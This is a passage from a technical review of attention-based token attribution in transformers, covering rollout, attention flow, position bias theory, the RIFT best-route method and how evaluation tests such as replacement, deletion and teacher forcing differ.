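Token 3 gives all three tokens equal weight in each layer, yet token 1 ends up with more than five times the score of token 3. This happens because token 1 keeps all the weight that reaches it, while tokens 2 and 3 pass part of theirs to earlier tokens.

Rollout's usual residual share of one half changes the rows to (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The two-layer scores are then

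(23, 17, 32)/72 = (0.32, 0.24, 0.44).

This profile is U-shaped because the last token's own state can stay in place at both layers and the first token collects indirect routes, while the middle token has less of each advantage. But the last token's score shrinks with every layer, as (2/3)^L. At four layers it falls below the middle token's, and at 28 layers the first token has 99.9% of the total. If attention had a share of 2% instead of 50%, the scores after 28 layers would be 0.18, 0.14 and 0.69 for the first, middle and last tokens, which is U-shaped again. Whether a deep model has a U-shaped profile therefore depends on how much each layer mixes the tokens.

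### From collapse to a U-shape

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that as depth grows, the attention in products of causal attention matrices converges to the first token, provided the model's weights and states stay bounded. The first token absorbs attention, as it does in random walks on a single matrix. The bounds guarantee that every layer moves at least a fixed share of the remaining attention to the first token, so the attention on all other tokens shrinks exponentially. A sliding window, which limits how far back a token can attend, slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it. If the first K tokens form a prefix that every token can attend to, the attention converges to those K tokens together.

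An encoding that favours nearby tokens works against this drift. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score by m for each position of distance, which makes the weight decay roughly like e^(−mx) over a distance of x. If a route covers the distance in several steps, the factors multiply to the same e^(−mx), so every route has the same penalty and their number matters again. For t + 1 layers, Wu and colleagues find that the total behaves like

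C(t + x, x) e^(−mx),

which peaks near x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, and 28 layers, the peak is about 22 tokens back, even though each layer on its own favours the closest tokens. This is only a rough guide to where a real model's scores peak, because the result holds up to constant factors that can differ between distances.

They also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from a list of eight items and labels. When the correct item was equally likely to be at any position, deeper networks favoured the start more strongly. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favoured both ends of the list, which suggests that data, as well as architecture, can produce the shape.

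Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that residual connections produce it before any training. The title refers to the finding that language models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from either end. In an untrained model, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to uniform. Chowdhury derives the exact powers of the uniform matrix, with and without residual connections, and a simpler formula for long prompts. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, its influence on the last token after H attention steps has the density

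(ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

The formula can be understood as a random walk backward through the prompt. At each step, the walker moves to a random position between the start and its current position, which typically divides its distance from the start by about 2.7. From token 2,048, it gets close to the first token in about eight steps. Rollout averages 14 steps in a 28-layer model, which is more than enough to reach the start of such a prompt.

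With a share α for attention, the last token keeps (1 − α)^H of the weight from routes that never move. Chowdhury compared the theory with the Jacobian of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on 2,048 tokens and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, hardly changed the profile. The correlation is less demanding than it looks, because any curve that falls steadily and then jumps at the last token ranks the positions in the same order. The small Wasserstein distance of 0.02 is better evidence for the formula. (This distance measures how far one would have to move influence, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length.)

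The "dead zone" that Chowdhury describes in the middle of the prompt, with influence of order 1/(H − 1)!, occurs only without residual connections. With them, routes with a single attention step contribute Hα(1 − α)^(H − 1) at every position, which is 0.38 for 24 layers and α = 0.04, compared with an average density of 1. The measurements don't show factorial suppression either, since peak influence was about 100 times trough influence before training and about 1,000 times after it. In the pretrained model, influence also spiked where unrelated 300-token excerpts met, so training had added a response to content on top of the general shape.

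### Measuring how much each layer mixes

In trained models, the share of attention has to be measured. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate it for each layer as

λ = (‖new state‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old state‖) / (2‖new state‖),

and use λA + (1 − λ)I in place of rollout's 0.5(A + I). This is the Shapley value of the attention output, with vector length as the payoff. If the old state has length 10 and the attention output has length 1, λ is 0.09 when they point the same way, 0.05 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposed.

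Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory separates three influences on the profile. The causal mask moves weight towards the start as layers accumulate, while a smaller λ and an encoding that favours recent tokens both keep it near the end. These results assume that later tokens attend to later positions on average, which was very nearly true of the matrices they used. The three influences don't guarantee a U-shape. In a three-token example that meets the condition, the middle token receives 84% of the weight.

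Wu and colleagues' result has been extended to infinite depth under similar boundedness conditions. If the sum of λ over all layers is infinite, the weight collapses onto token 1. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of the weight. A constant λ therefore always leads to collapse, however small it is. This doesn't tell us which case a real model belongs to, since the sum over a finite number of layers is always finite.

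Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten pretrained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For prompts of 256 tokens, they measured the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input token, then averaged the results at each position. They compared these averages with three versions of rollout.

| Version of rollout | Share of attention | Mean Wasserstein distance |
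|---|---|---|
| No residual connection | 1 | 0.62 |
| Abnar and Zuidema's | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Measured at each layer | λ | 0.09 |

The measured shares gave the best match in all 30 comparisons. On one of the collections, blanking out one token at a time gave distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10, similar to those obtained with gradients.

The other two versions are easy to beat, however. Where rollout puts nearly all its weight on the first token, its distance equals the average position of the measured influence, which is about 0.60 of the way through the prompt. A completely flat profile would then have a distance of between 0.10 and 0.26. The measured shares do better than that, but much of their improvement over 0.60 comes from not collapsing onto the first token. The distance also depends on how λ is measured. Using the attention output's length divided by the sum of the two lengths raised the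 mean distance on one text collection from 0.10 to 0.24.

A stronger test of the theory is to change how much the layers mix. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted changes were generally too large. For mpt-7b with a factor of 0.8, the share of the last 26 tokens rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the prediction was 8.9. The prediction uses the original attention weights, but in the real model those weights also change.

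### How closely the scores follow position

These theories concern averages over many prompts. Jin and colleagues measured how strongly the scores follow position within individual prompts. They scored 12 tokens in each of 192 prompts per model and correlated the ranking with the tokens' closeness to the answer. A correlation of −1 means the score ranks the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. They also compared each ranking with the effects of replacing the tokens.

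| Score | Closeness: base | Closeness: instruct | Replacement effect: base | Replacement effect: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.73 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attention flow | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Effective resistance, attention weights | −0.96 | −0.91 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Effective resistance, Jacobian weights | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Effective resistance, equal weights | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

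On new prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 cases with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. It followed position less closely in Llama 3.2, where its correlations with position were between −0.67 and −0.55. Across all the new datasets, the correlations with position ranged from −0.96 to −0.89 for effective resistance and from −0.91 to −0.54 for rollout.

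All flow from token s must enter the answer's position along the last-layer edges from tokens s through t. The total weight of those edges is therefore an upper limit on the flow, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B the flow equals this limit. Moving the source one token earlier adds that token's direct last-layer weight to the total. This weight is positive, so an earlier token always scores higher. For this model, a computationally intensive maximum-flow calculation over 28 layers therefore produces a running total of last-layer attention.

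The bias towards early tokens grows quickly as layers are added. Jin and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the first few layers, averaging over the two models. The correlation between effective resistance and token position was already −0.50 with two layers and −0.79 with four, and the correlations for attention flow were nearly identical. Rollout favoured recent tokens at first, with a correlation of 0.59 at two layers, but reached −0.66 with all 28.

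Depth doesn't fully explain the bias toward early tokens. Jin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch and found that effective resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with attention weights but only −0.16 with Jacobian weights. They conclude that the bias depends on how widely each token spreads its weight, since this determines how many paths carry a significant amount.

### Matching the average without ranking the tokens

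Herasimchyk and colleagues find that one version of rollout closely matches measured influence, while Jin and colleagues find that rollout predicts it poorly. The results differ partly because Jin and colleagues used a different version, with the half share, which Herasimchyk and colleagues also found to be a poor match.

Matching an average profile is also a different task from ranking the tokens in a prompt. For example, the most influential token might be second in one four-token prompt and third in another.

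| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence in prompt A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Influence in prompt B | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average influence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Score in both prompts | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The score matches the average exactly, with a Wasserstein distance of zero, but its Spearman correlation with the influence in each prompt is zero, and it misses the most influential token in both prompts. Averaging removes the differences in content that someone auditing a particular answer wants to find.

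For the five ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues remove all content from the attention weights and keep only the mask and the distance penalty. The resulting matrices are identical for every prompt, so an important number gets the same weights as a filler word at the same position. For the RoPE models, they average the weights over many prompts. They state that their target is systematic position bias, not the attribution of individual inputs.

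Position also explains little in Jin and colleagues' prompts, where the relevant facts could be almost anywhere. The correlation between a token's closeness to the answer and its measured effect was between −0.19 and 0.12 in every new dataset, so a score that mostly ranks tokens from earliest to latest can't do well. These low correlations don't rule out a U-shaped relationship, since a symmetrical U has no overall upward or downward trend.

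### Dividing out position

Abnar and Zuidema suggested from the start that the scores could be corrected for position. This requires a reference score for each position. For flow, equal weights give the divisor t − s + 1, as before. Equal weights are a poor reference for rollout because they ignore row normalisation. In the three-token example with uniform attention, the route counts are 3, 2 and 1. Dividing the rollout scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 by these counts gives 0.11, 0.12 and 0.44, so the corrected scores strongly favour the last token even though no token has any special content.

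A better reference for rollout would be its own score under uniform attention, with the same residual shares. In the earlier comparison with flow, the rollout scores were 0.25, 0.27 and 0.48. Dividing these by the uniform scores gives 0.78, 1.14 and 1.08, which puts token 2 first instead of token 3. One could also divide by the average score at each position over many prompts, which would account for the model's usual attention patterns.

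Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected scores and list this as a limitation, so their results don't show how well a corrected rollout would do. Rollout might benefit from correction, because its ranking isn't purely positional. Flow seems less likely to benefit. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, dividing by t − s + 1 turns the running total into the average last-layer weight of all tokens from s to the answer. A token 100 positions back supplies only one of the 101 weights in that average, so the score mostly describes the tokens after it. Subtracting neighbouring running totals would isolate the token's own weight, but that weight is its direct attention in the last layer, which can be read without calculating flow.

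Dividing by the average profile to correct for position can also hide a real preference, if the model relies more on the beginning and end of its prompt, as the gradient and blank-out measurements suggest. The corrected score shows which tokens matter more than usual for their position, so it may rank such a token in the middle above one at the end that affected the answer more.

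## RIFT: scoring a token by its single best route

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which scores each token by its single best route to the answer instead of adding up all its routes. This is one remedy if early tokens score high because they have so many routes.

### What makes a route good

Like effective resistance, RIFT treats each edge weight c in the layered graph as a conductance, so the edge has a resistance of 1/c. A route's resistance is the sum of its edges' resistances. A token's score is 1/R, where R is the smallest resistance of any route from that token to the position where the model predicts the answer. Effective resistance instead depends on all the routes, because current divides among them.

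The best route can also be chosen by a multiplicative score, which is the product of the route's edge weights. Another option is the widest path, the route whose weakest edge is strongest. These two criteria can favor different routes even when each route has only two edges.

| Edge weights | Product | Resistance | Weakest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.2 |

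The product is the same for both routes. RIFT ranks the second higher because resistance rises steeply as a weight approaches zero, so the 0.1 weight adds a lot of resistance to the first. The widest path gives the same ranking here, but it depends only on the weakest edge, so the two methods can disagree. For example, RIFT ranks a route with weights of 1 and 0.15 (resistance 7.7) above one with weights of 0.2 and 0.2 (resistance 10), while the widest path ranks them in the opposite order.

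*Metric and ultrametric inequalities for resistances in directed graphs* (2020) treats shortest routes and widest routes as cases of one family of resistances. One way to get from RIFT to the widest path is to raise each resistance to a power q before adding. Setting q = 1 gives RIFT, and as q grows, the ranking depends more and more on the largest resistance along each route.

The multiplicative score comes from Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*. Their models classify rows of a table, and each "token" is a group of related columns. To avoid averaging heads, they trained a model with one head per layer to imitate a model with several, then searched for the path with the largest product. They judged the results mainly by how often they agreed with other explanation methods. Such agreement can't show that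 any of the methods is right, and Treviño Gavito and colleagues say they aim for plausible explanations, which need not be faithful to the model.

### One backward sweep finds every best route

RIFT doesn't need to list all the routes to find the best one. Let R_l(i) be the smallest resistance from token i after layer l to the target. At the top layer, this is 0 for the target itself and infinite for every other token. The sweep then works downwards, one layer at a time:

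R_{l−1}(j) = min over i ≥ j of [1/c_l(i, j) + R_l(i)].

This finds the exact minimum, because the best route from a node must continue along the best route from whichever node it visits next.

In the three-token example used for rollout and flow, the upper-layer edges into token 3 from positions 1, 2 and 3 have weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so their resistances are 10, 3.33 and 1.67. Token 1 can reach token 3 by three routes. Staying in place and then crossing has a total resistance of 1 + 10 = 11, going through token 2 has a total of 3.33 + 3.33 = 6.67, and moving to position 3 at once has a total of 10 + 1.67 = 11.67. The best route is through token 2 because it has the lowest total resistance.

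| Source | RIFT | Multiplicative | Widest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Token 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Token 3 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

For token 1, the multiplicative score comes from a different route, which stays in place and crosses directly, because 1 × 0.1 is slightly more than 0.3 × 0.3.

The sweep processes each edge once, so it takes O(LT²) time for L layers and T tokens. For 200 tokens and 28 layers, it scores every source token for one target with about 563,000 additions and comparisons.

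Rollout for a single target uses the same kind of sweep, except that it multiplies weights along a route and adds up the routes. In *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) show that backpropagation, which computes gradients by summing over all paths through a network, finds the single strongest path if the addition is replaced with a maximum. This takes time proportional to the number of edges. The swap works if the operation along a route distributes over the operation that combines routes. RIFT meets this condition because a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c).

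Attention flow and effective resistance don't fit this scheme, because their routes compete for shared edges. They need a separate calculation for each source. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text, attention flow took about 73 seconds per prompt and effective resistance about 56 seconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for RIFT and 0.1 milliseconds for rollout.

### The replacement experiments

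Jin and colleagues tested RIFT by replacing tokens and measuring how much the model's output changed. They used four models: Qwen3-1.7B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The main test has 576 held-out prompts, in nine sets of 64.

Of these prompts, 448 are synthetic. Each contains several records, and the model has to answer with a letter from the right one. In 283 prompts the answer takes one lookup, in 34 it takes two linked lookups, and 131 belong to a variant called first-value. The other 128 prompts are questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, and each answer is a word the model can copy from the paragraph. For SQuAD, Jin and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly.

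They scored 12 tokens in each prompt and gave each token two different random replacements, for 13,824 replacements in total. The score has to predict the token's label, which is the average effect of its two replacements. They computed the Spearman correlation between score and label within each prompt, then averaged over prompts.

Before running this test, they explored the scores on 192 other prompts for each of the 1.7B models and fixed a decision rule. The rule specified 27 comparisons, with RIFT compared to token distance (which ranks nearer tokens higher), rollout and flow in each of the nine sets. Fixing the comparisons in advance matters because, with so many possible scores, models and labels, it is easy to find some combination in which a new method wins.

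| Model and prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT and one replacement | RIFT and the average of two | Lead over distance | Lead over rollout | Lead over flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base, mixed layouts | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, mixed layouts | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct, mixed layouts | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
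| Qwen3-1.7B base, interleaved prose | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, interleaved prose | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3B, mixed layouts | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3B, interleaved prose | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3B, SQuAD | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

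RIFT outperformed the baselines in all 27 comparisons, and the lower bound of every 95% interval for its lead was at least 0.16. None of the three baselines had a correlation above 0.37 in any set. These results show that, for prompts like these, RIFT predicts replacement effects better than standard rollout or flow.

Jin and colleagues picked one SQuAD question because its correlation was closest to the median. It asks what type of animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat. RIFT ranked the answer, "monkey", first among the 12 words, and it ranked the word with the second-largest effect second. Distance ranked the last words of the paragraph higher, and flow the first words.

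Jin and colleagues also report that RIFT predicts the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as a second replacement does. This sounds closer to the ceiling than it is, because the second replacement is itself a noisy measurement. If two replacements correlate at r, a score that knew a token's true average effect would correlate with either of them at roughly √r, which is 0.77 to 0.84 here. RIFT reaches 0.48 to 0.63. For the average of two replacements, Jin and colleagues put the attainable correlation at 0.86 to 0.91, compared with RIFT's 0.52 to 0.68. (Both estimates are rough, since the formulas assume independent errors and weren't made for rank correlations.)

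RIFT's lead also depends somewhat on the label. If the label keeps the sign of the effect, RIFT's correlations fall to between 0.29 and 0.47, as one might expect for a score that can't be negative, but they still exceed the baselines' maximum of 0.20. Two other labels use gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes. RIFT led in six of the seven synthetic sets with one and five with the other, and rollout matched or beat it for some of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

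### Simpler scores come close

After the main test, Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with more closely related scores on the same prompts. The widest path tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets and trailed it by 0.04 to 0.06 in the other five. The multiplicative score trailed significantly in seven sets, by up to 0.10. The strongest attention weight from the answer position to the token across all layers trailed in eight sets, by 0.05 to 0.20.

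These comparisons weren't part of the decision rule, but they are relevant to what makes RIFT work. They support choosing a single route over summing all of them, and give much less support to the resistance formula in particular. Jin and colleagues call their explanation of why it predicts influence so well a hypothesis.

More careful edge weights didn't help either. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector, an approach similar to that of Kobayashi and colleagues, gave correlations of 0.51 to 0.62 on the synthetic sets, about the same as plain attention. On SQuAD it gave 0.57 and 0.65, below the 0.68 and 0.67 from plain attention. For the 1.7B models, Jin and colleagues report results for edges based on each layer's Jacobian on two sets. These edges gave 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.53 and 0.63 for plain attention. In the encoder experiments, by contrast, ALTI's more careful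 edges clearly helped on long reviews.

### Finding the relevant record

A good part of RIFT's success comes from telling relevant tokens apart from irrelevant ones. On the synthetic prompts, an indicator that gives 1 to every token in the relevant records and 0 to all others correlates with the labels at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for RIFT. The indicator requires knowing in advance which records matter, so it isn't a competing method, but it shows that a correlation this high doesn't require ranking tokens within either group.

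This follows from how rank correlation works. If four of 12 tokens are relevant and have the four largest effects, an indicator that only marks whether each token is relevant gets a Spearman correlation of 0.82, however the effects are ordered within the relevant and irrelevant groups. Jin and colleagues note that their 12 scored tokens include more relevant ones than a random sample would, which makes the separation between the two groups count for more in the correlation.

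RIFT separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones very well. Given one of each, chosen at random from the synthetic sets, it ranks the relevant token higher 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 58% to 73% for rollout and 43% to 61% for flow. On SQuAD, it ranked the answer word first in 55 and 60 of the 64 prompts, while none of the three baselines did so in more than 13. This would be useful in itself for finding where in a document an answer came from.

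RIFT's ranking of the remaining tokens is harder to judge because their effects are small and noisy. On the synthetic sets, the agreement between effects measured with two different replacements is only 0.29 to 0.43, and RIFT's scores correlate with the effects at 0.19 to 0.33.

SQuAD gives better evidence of a finer ranking. The indicator there marks the answer word and the words that match the question. It reaches 0.61 and 0.60 in the two sets, and RIFT beats it in both. For the remaining words, RIFT's correlations of 0.44 and 0.42 are about as high as the agreement between two replacements.

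### Most of the best routes are single jumps

RIFT returns the best route along with the score, which shows where the route changes position. For the token that holds the answer, the best route changed position only once in 94% to 100% of the prompts in each set. It stays at the token's own position through the lower layers, then jumps to the answer position and stays there. Such a route is direct influence, which can be found without tracing a chain of tokens.

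In the synthetic prompts, 99% of the Qwen3 models' jumps came within one layer of layer 20 of 28 in the 1.7B versions and layer 25 of 36 in the 4B version. Llama's jumps were more spread out, most often at layer 16 of 28. Jin and colleagues suggest that this may be where the answer position reads the retrieved value, but they didn't test it causally. Since staying in place adds about the same amount to a route's score at every layer, the jump will mostly fall where average attention to the token peaks. Blocking that attention at layer 20, and separately at a few other layers, would show whether the peak matters.

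Other work also points to a direct read in tasks like these. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) finds a small number of heads in Vicuna and Llama-3-8B that attend cleanly to the answer in the text, and uses one of them for attribution. In a six-layer BERT choosing a verb form, Du and colleagues found that the strongest gradient path from the subject mostly followed the residual connection until the last layer, where it went through attention. About 76% of the gradient there ran through the subject's key vectors, which affect where a head attends. RIFT's edges can't distinguish this effect from copying the subject's content.

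Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, go further and use no routes at all. Their method, AT2, scores a source by the attention it receives directly from the generated text, multiplied by a learned coefficient for each head:

score(s) = Σ_l Σ_p θ_lp · attention_lp(s),

where l runs over layers and p over heads. They learn the coefficients θ by removing random parts of training prompts and fitting the changes in the model's output. On new prompts, AT2 predicted the effect of removals about as well as methods that perform many removals for every prompt. This also held when they traced a final answer back to the model's written reasoning. Simply averaging the heads was often quite inaccurate.

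RIFT also averages the heads, which may discard information more valuable than long routes. Comparing RIFT and VTRACE on the same prompts would help, particularly because Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE's direct weights did much worse than its sum over paths.

### Some evidence for longer routes

The count of single jumps covers only the token that holds the answer. Jin and colleagues' other results suggest that chains help rank the other tokens, but only indirectly, through comparisons between scores.

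If the residual connection gets half of each row, as in rollout, an edge to a different position has a weight of at most 0.5, and an edge to the same position has at least 0.5. Staying in place therefore can't be the weakest edge of a route that also moves between positions. So the widest path can rank tokens differently from the strongest direct attention weight only if, for some token, a route through other tokens scores higher than the direct route.

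Subtracting the published leads shows that the widest path did better than the strongest direct weight by 0.16 to 0.20 in three sets, all of them synthetic prompts with instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. In the other six sets the difference was between −0.02 and 0.07. The multiplicative score fits the same pattern, since it favors chains of jumps the least of the three path scores and trailed RIFT by 0.09 or 0.10 in those three sets. Suppose that staying in place for a layer has an edge weight of 0.5. A route with two jumps of weight 0.2 each then beats a route with one jump and one stay if the single jump's weight is below 0.2 for the widest path, 0.125 for RIFT and 0.08 for the multiplicative score.

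A likely source of these chains is the part of a record that identifies it. If a record links "Anna" to the letter K and the question asks for Anna's letter, the answer position can find the K if the state there already contains information about the name, as in the induction head described earlier. Replacing "Anna" would then change the answer even if the answer position never attended to "Anna" directly, and a route from "Anna" through K gives the name some credit. I find this plausible, but confirming it would require a breakdown of routes by token type.

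The two-hop prompts add little because there are only 34 of them, about 6% of the total, and even these may not need a path through an intermediate token. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a transformer trained on such tasks in which the query position first reads the linking item, then uses that to look for the final item in the next layer. The same position reads both items directly. RIFT reached 0.68 on the two-hop prompts, but token distance alone reached 0.50, because the relevant records often came right before the question.

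### Short prompts and one-token answers

Jin and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The prompts have at most 307 tokens, the models have at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer is a single token. The researchers measured influence only on the last position and replaced only one token at a time. No prompt includes reasoning that the model wrote before answering, so the experiments don't cover the text channel, where CAGE and VTRACE should be most useful.

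RIFT may also be harder to scale than its running time suggests. The sweep starts at the top layer, so it needs the attention matrices of all layers at once, and the fast attention code that most systems use doesn't return them. Even after averaging the heads, 28 full matrices at two bytes per weight take 5.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 560 gigabytes for one of 100,000. The reported speedup of 4,100 to 8,300 times over the replacement experiments leaves out the time needed to obtain these matrices, and it was measured against replacements run one at a time instead of in batches.

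The paper appeared on 12 October 2026 and seems to have no independent replications or published replies yet. The most useful replication would use longer prompts with written reasoning, choose the scored tokens at random, and include the widest path and AT2 among the comparisons fixed in advance.

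## How the tests differ and why their verdicts conflict

Yuan and colleagues report that VTRACE's largest gain came from adding up all paths, while Jin and colleagues found that scores of this kind mostly track position. Nobody can observe a token's true influence, so each group compared its scores with a different stand-in for it.

### What each test measures

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
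|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gradients | Effect of a tiny change to a token's input vector | Real edits are not tiny |
| Replacement of one token | Effect of swapping one token for another | Depends on the substitute; misses redundant evidence |
| Deletion and insertion | How fast the response becomes unlikely, or likely again, as tokens go or return in ranked order | Most inputs look unnatural |
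| Recovery of known evidence | Whether high scores fall on passages marked as relevant | The model may not have used those passages |
| Blocking attention | Effect of stopping some tokens from reading others | Attention shifts to other tokens |
| Regeneration | Effect of a change on what the model writes next | Sampling noise; the model may reach the same answer another way |

Gradients take little compute, but they can miss large effects. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with functions like log(1 + eˣ), which is nearly flat when x is very negative. At x = −8, the slope predicts that increasing x by 10 will raise the function by 0.003, but it rises by 2.1. The paper proposes adding second derivatives, which measure curvature. This hardly helps here, because the function is also almost straight at x = −8, and the new prediction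 is only 0.02.

Gradients and the effects of real edits differ in language models too. On Jin and colleagues' synthetic prompts, gradient × input, which multiplies a token's gradient by its input vector, correlated at only 0.18 to 0.33 with the effects of replacing tokens. A score can therefore match gradients well but replacement effects poorly, as rollout did on some of the Qwen3 prompts.

Replacing a token with a similar one keeps the prompt fairly natural. Jin and colleagues replaced a letter with an unused letter and a filler word with another filler word. The measured effect still varies with the substitute, and like blank-out, replacement can miss evidence that also appears elsewhere in the prompt. Jin and colleagues also scored a higher proportion of relevant tokens than a random sample would contain.

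Deletion and insertion tests treat redundant tokens differently. Suppose tokens A and B state the same fact, and either is enough for the model to produce the response. In a deletion test, the response stays likely until both are gone, so a good ranking has to put both near the top. In an insertion test, the response recovers as soon as one of them returns, so a ranking with A first and B last does equally well. If A and B instead state different facts and the model needs both, deleting either one makes the response unlikely, but recovery requires both, so only the insertion test requires both near the top. In both tests, about half of the measurements use inputs with at least half of the tokens missing, which are unlike the model's normal inputs.

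Tests that use known evidence avoid damaging the input, but their results can conflict with those of tests that damage it. On maths problems with Qwen 3 8B, Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five base attributions. Integrated gradients came first in coverage of the relevant sentences and fourth in the RISE deletion test. The two rankings of the five base attributions have a Spearman correlation of 0.1. The deletion test may favour two of them, perturbation and CLP, because they compute their scores by replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test does.

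### HETA's verdict on rollout

Pramanik and colleagues compared ten attribution methods, including rollout and their own method, HETA. HETA gives each token the score

M × (0.5 S + 0.5 D).

M is a rollout score for the target, weighted by the length of the token's value vectors. S measures curvature, and D measures how much masking the token shifts the model's prediction.

One test uses 2,000 constructed prompts, each with a passage from a story, then a science passage containing the answer, then a question. A method's score is the share of its attribution on the science passage minus the share on the story. Rollout came last on all four models, with scores between −0.39 and −0.52, while HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. The shares sum to 1, so no score can exceed 1 under the published definition, and the reported scores must have been calculated differently.

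A bigger problem with the design is that the evidence always comes second. Whatever the passages contain, a score that favours late tokens will do well on these prompts and one that favours early tokens will do badly. Putting the science passage first in half of the prompts would fix this. The model may also be able to answer without the passage. The example question is about which part of a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place in, and a language model has probably learned the answer in training. In Jin and colleagues' synthetic prompts, by contrast, the answer is a letter that the model can only get from the prompt.

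On three other datasets, Pramanik and colleagues perturbed the input according to each method's scores and measured how the model's predictions changed. HETA came first in all 18 comparisons in their main table. But D already includes a masking experiment for every token, so HETA, unlike rollout, starts with the kind of information that the test measures. Rollout's results were uneven. With GPT-J, it scored 0.25 on one of the two measures for questions about stories and 1.91 for biographies, where only HETA did better. Removing M, the part based on rollout, lowered HETA's results on every measure, so M does seem to contribute something.

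Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using the published HETA code. The table shows the number of benchmarks on which each method did better with Qwen3-VL-8B, for image and text tokens ranked together.

| Measure | Rollout better | HETA better |
|---|---|---|
| RISE insertion | 5 | 1 |
| RISE deletion | 1 | 5 |
| MAS insertion | 6 | 0 |
| MAS deletion | 6 | 0 |

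Every row uses the same model, prompts and responses, so only the measure can explain why HETA wins one row and loses the others. When only image patches counted, rollout won all 24 comparisons. The choice of model also matters, since HETA did better at joint RISE insertion on all three benchmarks tested with InternVL3.5-8B.

### Holding the response fixed

VTRACE's deletion and insertion tests use teacher forcing. After changing the prompt, the evaluator feeds the original response back into the model and records the probability of each word given the new prompt and the original words before it. Yuan and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the whole response. Scoring a response this way takes one forward pass and no sampling, so it needs little compute and the results are repeatable.

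But holding the words fixed blocks any influence through the text channel. In the apple problem, if the 12 in the prompt is changed to 15 and the working stays the same, the model is still likely to answer 40. If the model rewrote the working, it would get 4 × 15 = 60 and then 52. Testing each prompt with each version of the working can separate the two kinds of influence.

| Set-up | Number in prompt | Number in working | Answer if the model relies on the working | Answer if it recalculates from the prompt |
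|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Teacher forcing | 15 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Swapped working | 12 | 15 | 52 | 40 |
| Regeneration | 15 | 15 | 52 | 52 |

Replacing the working that comes between the prompt and the answer, while keeping the prompt the same, isolates the influence that passes through that text. None of the main tests of VTRACE or CAGE does this.

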